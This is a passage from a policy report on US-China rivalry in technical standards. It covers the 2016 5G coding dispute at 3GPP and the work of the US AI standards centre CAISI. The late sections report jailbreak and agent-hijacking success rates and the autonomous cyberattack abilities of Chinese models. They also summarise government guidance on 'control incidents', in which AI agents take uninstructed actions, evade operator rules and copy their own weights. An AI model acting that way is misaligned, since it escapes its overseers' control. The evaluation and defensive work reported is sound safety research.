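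This evidence has limits, some of which Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge. Companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. The sample is small, and its fifteen submissions cover all technologies and date from before most governments paid much attention to frontier AI. There are also cases of misconduct. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings were under orders to vote for a proposal from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker.

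Exovera's study reached a similar view of the main international bodies, which carries some weight because Exovera took the Chinese challenge seriously. The study found that the vast majority of industry experts and other participants trusted the rules of ISO and IEC to stop any one country from gaining outsized influence across the system. ITU's standards arm was the exception. Exovera still advised close monitoring of the committees on emerging technologies, including those under JTC 1, the parent of SC 42.

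SC 42 offers a small test of the early fears. The committee met in Beijing in April 2018, a few months after its founding, and DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* warned that Chinese success there could favour government-driven technical organisations over independent civil society. Yet nothing in the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's best-known standard, appears to reflect Chinese political priorities.

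Much Chinese influence is also ordinary. A government that pays engineers to write a strong first draft is not necessarily breaking any rule, and other countries are free to do the same. Sheehan and Feldgoise concede that even fair influence can add to the power of the Chinese state, through patent revenue or through values built into technical details, but they say it is debatable how worrying this is. Like Wong and Fedasiuk, they want the United States to take part more, though the two pairs disagree about how alarmed Washington should be.

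According to the Finnish research, many of China's reasons for writing standards are domestic. The government wants to spread technology through its own economy, reduce its dependence on foreign patents and get companies to work together. In 2017, for example, the state chose Baidu, a Chinese technology company, to build a national platform for autonomous driving, and gave it public space for testing. Baidu shared tools with other firms and more than 240 universities, and later led the drafting of China's first two standards for self-driving buses. Those standards were useful to Baidu and Chinese bus makers whether or not foreign cities adopted them.

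Chinese companies also have some independence from the state in setting standards. Zhu found that the organisations drafting China's national AI standards were all private companies or academic institutes, working under state guidance. Zhu and colleagues add that generative AI developers do not generally share the authorities' interest in social stability, which makes content rules hard to standardise even within China.

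Standards work done for domestic reasons can still cause harm abroad. Zhu and colleagues themselves argue that both great powers need to spread their technology abroad, and that standards are a main channel for it. But motives affect how to interpret Chinese activity, because a proposal at ISO may be part of a plan for global influence, or it may come from a company that wants a subsidy and an achievement to list in its annual report.

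### What the counts measure

Much of the alarm rests on numbers. AEI's *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will* cites China's share of leadership positions in ITU technical committees, which exceeded 30 percent in 2021. Exovera assembled the fullest set of figures, though they stop in 2022 and cover all technologies:

| Measure | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
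| ISO committee and subcommittee secretariats | December 2012 to July 2022 | From 51 to 76 | From 119 to 92 |
| ISO working group convenorships | December 2012 to December 2021 | From 75 to 226 | From 534 to 421 |
| ITU members (companies, universities and agencies) | December 2012 to July 2022 | From 16 to 106 | From 114 to 118 |
| Yearly contributions to ITU study groups | 2012 to 2021 | From 448 to 1,055 | Roughly 150 to 250 throughout |

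China has risen in both organisations, but its position in them differs greatly. In ITU, Chinese entities sponsored or co-sponsored 53 percent of all contributions in 2021. In ISO, China held about a tenth of the secretariats in 2022, still fewer than the United States. Sheehan and Feldgoise ranked China sixth for secretariats in 2021 and third, behind Britain and Germany, for the number of committees it took part in.

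The ITU totals are high partly because many of the roles, such as supporting a project or submitting a document, are open to any number of members. From 2017 to 2021, a Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur helped run 69 percent of the ITU's working-level study topics. Yet China chaired only two of the 11 study groups, the same number as Japan and South Korea. China did about as well as other active members when countries had to compete for a post.

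The Chinese share of ITU work also depends on which projects are counted. Chinese companies supported 646 of the 2,766 ITU projects under way between 2017 and 2022, or 23 percent. Most projects listed no supporters, and excluding them raises the share to 65 percent. Both figures are correct, so a writer can pick whichever suits the argument. Approval is no sign of quality either, because only two of the 2,766 projects ended as "not approved".

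Chinese officials have their own reasons to produce high participation figures in standards work. Standards personnel fill in forms reporting how many posts they hold, votes they cast and meetings they attend. In 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang District offered up to 30,000 yuan to an organisation that helped write an international standard. Exovera reports that some government bodies encouraged contributors to split their submissions, which inflates the total, and experts complained of proposals that solved no real problem.

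Counts of leadership positions or standards can also miss a country's influence. Chinese experts wrote ISO's reference architecture for the Internet of Things, a basic description of how connected devices fit together, even though China held no formal leadership position in the relevant working groups. Later standards build on such documents, so one of them may matter more than dozens of narrow standards. Some participants think being trusted by the others in the room matters more than anything an outsider could count.

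The latest official figure has these problems. On 24 November 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 are foundational, covering areas such as data governance, human-computer interaction, security and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The agency also said China and other countries had jointly developed a guideline on generative AI risks.

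Xinhua does not explain what "led" means. China's reporting forms have separate counts for standards its experts led and standards they merely took part in, so the word should mean more than participation, but it could still describe several roles. For the proposed standard on testing whether a model helps with a cyberattack, China's national body might submit the original proposal, a Chinese engineer might edit the text with a British colleague, and a Chinese convenor might chair the working group while Americans wrote most of the technical content. China could plausibly claim to have led the standard based on any of these roles, and Britain and the United States could claim to have led it too.

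Outsiders have little means of checking how much influence China has on these standards. ISO does not publish the authors or country of origin of its standards, and neither ISO nor ITU publishes records of the votes and discussions behind them. Even a perfect count of standards by country would give a vocabulary list the same weight as a demanding safety test. To judge Chinese influence on frontier safety, one would need to know which provisions on severe risks Chinese experts proposed or opposed, and what the committee did with them.

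## What rivalry did to the 5G standard

ISO and ITU keep their votes and discussions private, but 3GPP publishes the papers that companies submit to its meetings and names the companies behind each proposal. Its records on 5G therefore show much more closely how rivalry affects a committee's work. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (Barrett, 2024) traces the fear that countries will capture international standards to the 5G debate of the 2010s, and notes that the fear has since spread to AI and quantum technology.

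The best-known 5G dispute took place in 2016 and concerned error-correcting codes.

### Three ways to repair a noisy signal

A radio signal picks up noise on its way through the air, so some of its ones and zeros arrive wrong. An error-correcting code adds extra bits to each block of data, which help the receiver find and correct these errors. The simplest kind of extra bit is a parity bit, which the sender sets so that a group of bits contains an even number of ones. If the receiver counts an odd number, at least one bit in the group has changed. Better codes correct more errors with fewer extra bits, which allows faster downloads or a longer range at the same power.

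Companies proposed three error-correcting codes for 5G. One of them, the turbo code, was already used for data in 3G and 4G, according to the market analysts at ABI Research. The sender calculates two sets of extra bits, one from the data in its original order and one from a shuffled copy. The receiver runs two decoders, which exchange estimates of the data until they converge.

Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes use many overlapping parity checks, each covering only a few bits. A decoder can run many of these checks at once, so LDPC codes suit very high speeds. By 2016, commercial chips were already using them to handle several gigabits per second.

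Polar codes were the newest of the three, and no commercial product used them yet. The sender combines the bits so that some positions in the block become very reliable and others almost useless. It puts the data in the reliable positions and fills the rest with values the receiver already knows. The usual decoder works out the bits one at a time, using each result to help with the next. This method works well for short blocks but is hard to speed up for long ones.

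Companies that owned polar patents also had a financial interest in the choice. ABI Research notes that those patents were still in force, whereas the basic LDPC patents had expired. The owners could hope for royalties from every 5G phone if 3GPP chose polar codes.

### How 3GPP split the decision

3GPP needed codes for two kinds of traffic. The data channel carries what the user asks for, such as videos and web pages. The control channel carries short instructions, such as when a phone may transmit. 3GPP's engineers chose the codes for both channels over three meetings between August and November 2016.

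At the first meeting, in Gothenburg, each type of code had both Chinese and non-Chinese supporters. Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel wanted LDPC for data, and so did the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and vivo. In its own analysis, ZTE found LDPC easier to build than turbo or polar codes. Ericsson, LG, NEC and a Chinese research group, CATT, wanted to keep turbo codes for lower speeds. Huawei proposed polar codes, with support from China Mobile, China Unicom, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone.

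LDPC was the favourite after the Gothenburg meeting. The chairman asked companies to bring further details to the next meeting, "especially focusing on LDPC", according to the chairman's notes, which Ericsson, Sony and others reproduced in 3GPP's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016). Companies also had to agree on the technical observations that justified their choice.

TechNode (2018) reports that in Lisbon in October, only Huawei still wanted polar codes alone for the data channel, while most Chinese manufacturers now favoured a combination of LDPC for large blocks and polar codes for small ones. Deutsche Telekom, the Canadian operators Bell and Telus, and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek also signed the combined proposal. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, stayed with LDPC alone.

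A proposal needed more than 71 percent of the votes, according to a Lenovo executive whose account appears in China Policy's *global 5G standards*. He recalled that the companies accepted the LDPC code for larger blocks of data at about three in the morning. They did not decide which code to use for smaller blocks, or the exact boundary between smaller and larger blocks, which would fall somewhere between 128 and 1,024 bits.

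The final split came at the third meeting, in Nevada in November, where LDPC won the whole data channel and polar codes won the control channel. Lenovo voted for polar codes this time, and Huawei publicly thanked it. Within days, Caixin Global's *China Finds Place at Global Tech Table with 5G Win* (2016) presented the result as a national success.

The split had a reasonable technical basis. Control messages are short, and polar codes do best on short messages. In simulations by their supporters, polar codes needed 1.5 decibels less signal than the 4G control code at the same complexity, or about 30 percent less power. Other companies doubted that decoders would be efficient enough. 4G had also used one code for data and another for control. In August, the companies that wanted to keep and improve the 4G control code included Ericsson, Nokia and LG, so the contest over the control code was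 also not simply between China and the United States.

Nearly ten years after 3GPP chose LDPC and polar codes for 5G, its *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), written for a February meeting, takes both as the baseline for 6G. ZTE and Apple jointly moderated the discussion at a meeting the previous October, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2025). The reuse of both codes makes it hard to argue that rivalry gave 5G a bad code, but it does not prove that the 2016 choice was the best available, because companies save money by reusing designs they already have.

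### Did companies vote by nationality?

3GPP prefers consensus to formal votes, so there are few votes to analyse, but the lists of companies that signed each coding proposal are a rough substitute. Six Chinese companies signed the LDPC proposal in August, and by October all six had signed the proposal to combine LDPC with polar codes. Huawei had worked hard to win support, and shared nationality probably played a part.

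However, MediaTek and the American company InterDigital made the same move, and the combined proposal still used LDPC for the large blocks. Several Indian organisations signed both that proposal and the one for LDPC alone. A company could reasonably see the combination as a way to end the argument.

Lenovo's change of vote is the clearest sign of national loyalty. Its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, wrote that before the Nevada vote Lenovo had considered "the country's overall industrial cooperation, innovation, and development". It then chose polar codes, although it had done very little technical work on them. If this is accurate, at least one company put national interest ahead of its own engineering. But Liu wrote this in May 2018, when he badly needed to show that Lenovo was patriotic.

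The criticism had started on 9 May 2018, when a post about Lenovo's first vote spread on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Critics accused the company of "selling out China" by failing to support Huawei. The United States had recently imposed a seven-year ban on ZTE buying American components, and Caixin Global's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018) links the anger to the country's sudden awareness of how much it depended on foreign technology. Liu published his letter a week later. He said Huawei's founder had no complaint against Lenovo, and the two men agreed that Chinese companies should be united.

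Some people in China disapproved of the campaign. Nearly 100 technology leaders, including the founders of Alibaba and Baidu, defended Liu in an open letter that called such politicisation "a sad thing for society", according to Caixin Global's *Lenovo Spotlights China’s Worrisome Mixing of Technology and Nationalism* (2018). A comment in a Beijing newspaper, reprinted in China Daily's *Normal for firms to vote for technical standards* (2018), described the 2016 discussions as purely technical.

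Lenovo switched from Qualcomm's proposal to Huawei's in November 2016, about eighteen months before it faced a backlash at home. Some American accounts have since reversed that order. In a version that Defense One (2021) reported from one of its own events, Lenovo's representative switched after the backlash, so public pressure appears to have changed a technical decision.

The uproar could not have affected the coding decision, but it may have affected later ones. After May 2018, any Chinese engineer who preferred a foreign proposal knew that supporting it might provoke similar anger if the public found out. The orders to vote for Huawei that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 are consistent with such pressure, though they do not establish a link to the uproar. 3GPP's public record lets outsiders check claims about Chinese influence, but it also let angry commentators find Lenovo's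 vote, which complicates the case for more open standards bodies.

Commercial pressure can also look like national loyalty. CircleID (2018) argued that equipment makers such as Nokia and Ericsson did not dare to oppose the big Chinese operators, which were by far their largest customers. The article found no evidence that Chinese influence had made the standards better or worse.

The few broader assessments suggest open conflict was unusual. ITIF, a Washington think tank that takes the threat of unfair Chinese tactics seriously, found in 2021 that conflict in 3GPP was rare and that national representation was not dramatically skewed. Sheehan and Feldgoise add that reports of Chinese bloc voting tend to come from bodies with government members, such as the ITU. Neither work includes a statistical test of voting by nationality, which would need many more recorded votes than 3GPP produces.

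### Shares of members, papers, chairs and patents

In October 2021, 185 of 3GPP's 764 members, or 24 percent, were Chinese, according to SESEC. A proposal needs 71 percent of the votes to pass, so a group with more than 29 percent can block it. If every member voted, the Chinese members could not have blocked a proposal without help from others, let alone passed one. A bloc that sends all its members to a poorly attended meeting, however, has a larger share of the votes.

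CircleID quoted a trade-press estimate that Chinese participants supplied 30 percent of contributions in 2018 and led 40 percent of projects. The trade press did not explain how it had counted, and counts by country can hide how few companies make most of the contributions. MacTech (2020) reported a study by the research firm Strategy Analytics, which found that 13 companies had submitted more than 78 percent of the 5G papers in the first two 5G releases. In Finland and Sweden, one or two firms account for most of the national total, so neither country's contributions represent a broad national bloc.

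Which company led also depends on the measure. In the same study, Huawei submitted the most papers, Ericsson held the most chairs, and Nokia had the highest share of its papers approved (Alleven, 2020). ABI Research's own count put Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia ahead in both submitted and approved papers, but ABI Research warned that such counts alone cannot identify the leaders (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *ABI Research*, 2023).

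The most careful evidence concerns chairs, who decide when a group has reached consensus. For Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, the raw material was 202,451 attendance records from 2,720 meetings of 3GPP groups between 1999 and early 2019. They worked out where people lived mainly from the telephone numbers on the attendance lists. They counted vice-chairs as chairs. Their figures for 2014 to 2017 cover the period of the coding dispute:

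| Place of residence | Share of 3GPP attendees | Share of 3GPP chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 34% | 59% |
| North America | 24% | 17% |
| China | 19% | 8% |
| Japan | 8% | 10% |
| South Korea | 8% | 1% |
| Rest of the world | 7% | 5% |

People living in China held far less than their share of the chairs, while people living in Europe held more than half. These figures count people by where they lived, not by employer, so a Huawei engineer in Germany would count as European. By 2021, however, SESEC found that Chinese organisations held 20 chair and vice-chair posts, more than those of any other country, followed by the United States with 12. SESEC counted European countries separately, which makes China's lead look larger than it would beside Europe as a whole.

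Baron and Kanevskaia then tested what helps a person become a chair by comparing the person chosen in each of 110 appointments with everyone else who had attended that group's meetings in the previous year. Experience mattered most. Chairs had attended an average of 113 3GPP meetings, about twice as many as other participants. After allowing for experience and patents, Baron and Kanevskaia found no clear advantage from working for one of the five most active companies, which included Huawei, Ericsson and Qualcomm.

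*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, by Baron and Kanevskaia, gives little support to the idea that China had taken over 3GPP, even though Qualcomm and Intel, which compete with Huawei, were among the funders of Baron's research centre. The paper found that people from European companies had the clearest regional advantage in becoming chairs. It also found that Huawei was hiring far more people with standards experience than any other company, which was a sensible way to win more chair positions later, given how much experience counts. These findings are reassuring about how 3GPP picks its chairs, but they reveal little about how chairs behave once in the job.

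Patent shares are the least reliable of the four measures because companies decide which of their own patents to declare essential to a standard, and those hoping for royalties have good reason to declare many. ABI Research (2024) reports that declarations grew rapidly between 2017 and 2019, just before 5G networks launched worldwide. MLex (2026) reports that Chinese companies' share of 5G essential patents has continued to rise, but a rising share may partly reflect a greater willingness to declare patents.

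In Baron and Kanevskaia's data, the overwhelming majority of patent declarations at 3GPP relate to just one of its main technical groups, which handles radio. Engineers settle most security questions in a different group, where there is much less to gain from owning the chosen technology.

### What happened to security

One security feature in 5G protects the subscriber's identity. Every SIM card holds a permanent number that identifies the subscriber to the network. In earlier generations, a network could ask a phone to send this number unencrypted. Police and criminals could exploit this with a fake base station, often called an IMSI catcher, that collected the numbers of nearby phones. By doing this repeatedly, they could track where a person went.

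5G offers a remedy in which the phone encrypts the part of its permanent number that identifies the subscriber before sending it. The phone uses a public key that the home operator stores on the SIM card, and only the home operator has the private key to decrypt the result. A fake base station receives a string that differs each time and does not reveal whose phone sent it.

3GPP's security specification requires phones and home networks to be able to do this, but does not require every operator to use it. An operator can choose a "null scheme", which leaves the number readable. Phones also use the null scheme if the operator has not put a key on the SIM card, and they may use it for some emergency calls.

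Published accounts of the 5G rivalry describe fights over codes, patents and chairs, but no comparable fight between Chinese and Western companies over this feature. The option also has simpler explanations. It lets operators offer 5G to customers without replacing their older SIM cards, and some governments have an interest in keeping phones identifiable. On the available evidence, rivalry neither strengthened nor weakened the feature. The weakness it addresses was well known long before Huawei became a concern, so engineers had enough reason to fix it without the rivalry.

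Perhaps more surprisingly, rivalry did not make the protection compulsory. Western governments argued about 5G security for years, but they concentrated on who supplied the equipment rather than on the obvious step of requiring every operator to encrypt subscriber identities. Baron and Kanevskaia list several of the resulting measures, including a ban on US federal agencies buying Chinese telecommunications equipment.

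Banning a supplier may prevent sabotage or spying by that supplier, but it does not fix weaknesses in the standard itself. *CellularS2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models reason about mobile network security, notes that design flaws in 3GPP specifications can spread to networks around the world. The paper does not discuss rivalry, but its point implies that even a network built entirely by Ericsson would leave identities exposed if its operator chose the null scheme.

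The dispute over suppliers also affected standards meetings. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology, and some US engineers stopped attending standards meetings until the Commerce Department changed the rules in 2020. 3GPP and IEEE announced their own restrictions but lifted them after members objected, according to Baron and Kanevskaia. For a short time, 3GPP chairs had to open meetings with a statement about US export controls.

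Light Reading's *Souring US-China Relations Could Cast Shadow Over 5G Standards-Setting Process* reported that executives from AT&T, Sprint and FirstNet, the US network for emergency services, had earlier missed a 3GPP meeting that Huawei hosted in Shenzhen. None of them gave a reason. 5G still remained a single standard. An official from the GSMA, which represents mobile operators, told Che, a reporter at the *South China Morning Post*, that 3GPP had not excluded any Chinese companies and that a geographical split was unlikely.

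### How far the comparison with AI goes

5G remained a single standard despite the rivalry largely because everyone needed one. A phone that used the wrong code could not connect to the network, so Huawei and Qualcomm both had more to lose from a split than from a compromise. Frontier safety standards lack this pressure, because Chinese and American developers could follow different tests and their models would still work. Separate tests would cost more for companies that sell in both markets, but this is a much weaker reason to agree. 5G is therefore poor evidence that a single frontier safety standard would survive the same rivalry.

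Another large difference is that few patent royalties are at stake in a frontier safety standard. That removes one of the main causes of conflict in 5G, but also one of the main reasons companies sent so many good engineers to the meetings.

Voting also works differently in SC 42 than in 3GPP. The 185 Chinese members of 3GPP could take part separately, so it made sense to ask whether they acted together, whereas in SC 42 they would share China's single vote. An incident like Lenovo's could still happen in an SC 42 working group, but it would not show up in the ballot. Barrett, who studied ISO and IEC, found that China had become the most active participant across the two, but that any capture or distortion was "yet to become apparent".

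One lesson from 5G that carries over to AI is that engineers can resist national loyalty when they have good measurements. ZTE reported that LDPC was easier to build than Huawei's preferred code, which it could do because the companies broadly agreed on what to measure. Even with plenty of simulations, they argued in Lisbon until three in the morning about how hard each decoder would be to build. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are much less settled than tests for error-correcting codes, so an expert who wants to support a rival country's proposal has less evidence to point to, and a critic at home can more easily call the choice political.

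The form of the 5G compromise may be harder to copy for frontier AI. 3GPP could assign the data channel to one code and the control channel to another, so each side got something that worked. A capability threshold is harder to split. If one group of countries wants developers to stop at a low level of hacking ability and another wants a much higher one, a level in the middle may satisfy nobody, and the easiest way to reach agreement is to let each developer choose its own level.

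Rivalry probably did not cause the weakness in 5G's identity encryption, but a frontier safety standard could have the same weakness. The 5G standard includes a strong safeguard and requires everyone to build it, but lets network operators leave it off. A frontier safety standard could similarly require every developer to be able to run a hacking test, but let each one decide whether to run it before a release.

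## Whether rivalry brings money and experts to safety work

Patent royalties drew engineers to 5G, but frontier safety standards offer none, so they need another source of money and experts. Optimists about rivalry argue that fear of China will bring in both.

The argument is that fear of falling behind China makes politicians pay attention to AI, and that this attention leads them to approve budgets and hire staff. The staff then write tests and guidance, which committees can turn into standards. Any of these steps can fail. For example, politicians can hold hearings without approving new money, and a well-funded agency can spend its time on something other than severe risks.

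CAISI is the best place to check whether rivalry brings money and experts to safety work, because its instructions include both competing with China and testing for dangerous capabilities. In the second half of 2026, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Most of the centre's documents use the older name.

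### CAISI's mandate

When the Commerce Department announced CAISI's priorities in June 2025, SSTI, an American association for regional innovation policy, reported that the centre would help develop guidelines and voluntary standards and sign voluntary agreements with AI developers. The current priorities, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, still include those tasks. They also include leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

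The centre also has openly competitive tasks. It must compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A larger budget could therefore pay for a better test of whether models help with biological weapons, or for another comparison of American and Chinese models, and nobody could tell which from the total alone.

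### Attention came, but little money followed

CAISI has drawn political attention. At a House hearing on the administration's AI Action Plan in January 2026, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, said it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page).

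CAISI gets about a tenth of that. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to have more money, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. The two figures may count different things, but both are small for an agency that is supposed to test every important model.

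For the hopeful argument, whether funding has grown matters more than how large it is. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a vendor's blog post and so a weak source, reports that the $10 million for 2026 matches what Congress provided in 2024 and 2025. If so, the centre's core funding did not change after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, or after the Action Plan described AI as a contest that July. A flat budget can still be a success if the alternative was a cut, and lawmakers raised NIST's overall funding around the start of 2026 after proposals to reduce it. Fear of China may have helped protect the centre's funding, but it did not bring in much more.

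The same post lists another $45 million for NIST's other AI work. Together the two sums come to $55 million, about 3 percent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget. This is the closest figure to a total for American public support of AI standards, but it overstates spending on safety work because much of NIST's AI research has nothing to do with frontier models.

Staffing has been less stable than funding. In March 2026 CAISI invited outside AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). A month later the administration hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was running the centre as acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to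 move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

Critics quoted by ABC News fear that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think it could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* favours a law that would protect the centre from political influence, and says the resulting stability could attract talent. The bill it discusses, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would add only a little to the centre's budget.

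### What CAISI tested

CAISI's best-known work is a series of evaluations of Chinese models. The Action Plan ordered them, so they are the clearest case of rivalry producing technical work. The first covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and later reports applied similar methods to newer models:

| Chinese model and date of report | Ability | Safeguards or political content |
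|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | 40% on Cybench, a hacking test, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, and 7% in English |
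| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | About 8 months behind the US frontier | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Refused none of ten tasks that involved building attacks |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with Britain) | Reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models | Did not refuse to attempt cyberattacks |

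The DeepSeek models were vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. They were also vulnerable to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on the most secure of the three DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models.

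Several of these tests are relevant to the earlier example of a model that helps with a cyberattack. ExploitBench gives a model a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and asks for the most powerful attack the model can build. The network attack takes place on a simulated company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gave it initial access, but noted that the simulation had no active defenders.

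To estimate how far one model trails another, CAISI uses a method from school testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

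CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. This gap means that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance. DeepSeek's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

### Whether others can check the results

CAISI published much of its method, including its benchmarks and computing set-up. It reproduced some of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out errors, and fixed its overall set of tests in advance so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. The choice of tests matters because DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks put V4 Pro only about two months behind the American frontier.

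Some of the tests are private, including one on rewriting software in another programming language and the sets of malicious requests used to test safeguards. Keeping them private stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also means outsiders can't check the results themselves. Public tests can also give different results on different runs. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of early July and 24 percent in the joint report two weeks later.

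In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI also ran the same tests on American models, but under different conditions. It tested ability with the American models' outer filters off, to measure the most the models could do, and tested safeguards with the filters on, as they are for the public. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, may add to its own service. It warned that testing Z.ai's service could give different results, especially on safeguards.

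This is a reasonable way to test an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can avoid the developer's filters. But the American models in that comparison were all closed, so the effect of openness on the gap in safeguards can't be separated from that of Chinese practice. Testing an American open-weight model alongside GLM-5.2 would have helped to distinguish them.

### Choosing targets by nationality

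An evaluator that chooses which models to test by nationality gives people reason to distrust it, even if its results are accurate. Since the centre became CAISI in June 2025, every model assessment NIST lists for it has been of a Chinese model. Before then, it had published pre-deployment tests of American models, done with the British institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the problem worse when he introduced the first DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". A Chinese developer, or a standards delegate from a neutral country, could fairly ask whether CAISI would have published the opposite result.

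Some of the reports' findings favour the Chinese models, and an agency that wanted only propaganda would probably have left them out. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, although in Chinese it was as heavily censored as any Chinese model the centre had tested.

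British tests offer some outside confirmation of CAISI's findings. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own 70 narrow cyber tests, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, and found GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released 4.3 months earlier. CAISI's report matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to the same model. The British institute placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between American models from August and November 2025, which is slightly more favourable than CAISI's overall estimate. Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together, so the British results will not satisfy every sceptic, but they make invented or badly distorted numbers unlikely.

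The choice of which models to evaluate is harder to defend. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview, an American model, scores highest for building cyberattacks, but it appears in an appendix as a reference point. A reader looking for the most dangerous model in the table would not find it from the title or summary. An evaluation scheme meant to support an international standard would need to choose models by capability, regardless of where the developer is based, and give each one its own report.

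Rivalry may also have affected which results stayed public. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded to reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked the White House to let the centre continue, partly because it had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out the following month. In November, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, but this is hard to reconcile with NIST's list, which also includes new guidance and an item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. If there was a halt, it exempted some work, including work on Chinese models.

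### Work aimed at severe risks

The evaluations measure models but do not set standards, because they contain no capability threshold and do not specify what a developer should do about a bad result. Their methods, such as a fixed set of tests and a common scale for comparing models, are what will remain useful to a standards committee.

CAISI's guidance comes closer to what a frontier safety standard would need. In October 2026 it issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is about "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets around its operator's rules or security. The agencies advise developers to:

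- limit an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, and watch for ways it could copy its own weights;
- build a means of stopping the agent quickly;
- assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings;
- check and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident, and notify the government.

This is specific advice on loss of control, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not single out. The advice is voluntary and sets no threshold, but a committee could turn several of the practices into requirements with few additions. In their introduction, the agencies give the behaviour and hacking skills of advanced agents as the reason for the work and do not mention China. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) also describes the work as preparation for agents that go rogue.

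In November the centre followed with a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. The testers in the earlier cyberattack example found uplift. An agreed way to measure it would fill one of the largest gaps in the existing standards.

The best evidence for the hopeful argument is a workshop on AI incidents that NIST held in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that the event drew more than 400 participants and was held in response to an instruction in the AI Action Plan. The plan that called for evaluations of Chinese models therefore also led to work on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The October practices, which came out five months later, were aimed at the kind of developers whose readiness the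 workshop report identified as an area for future work. Rivalry could have helped by giving safety work a place in a plan that the White House cared about.

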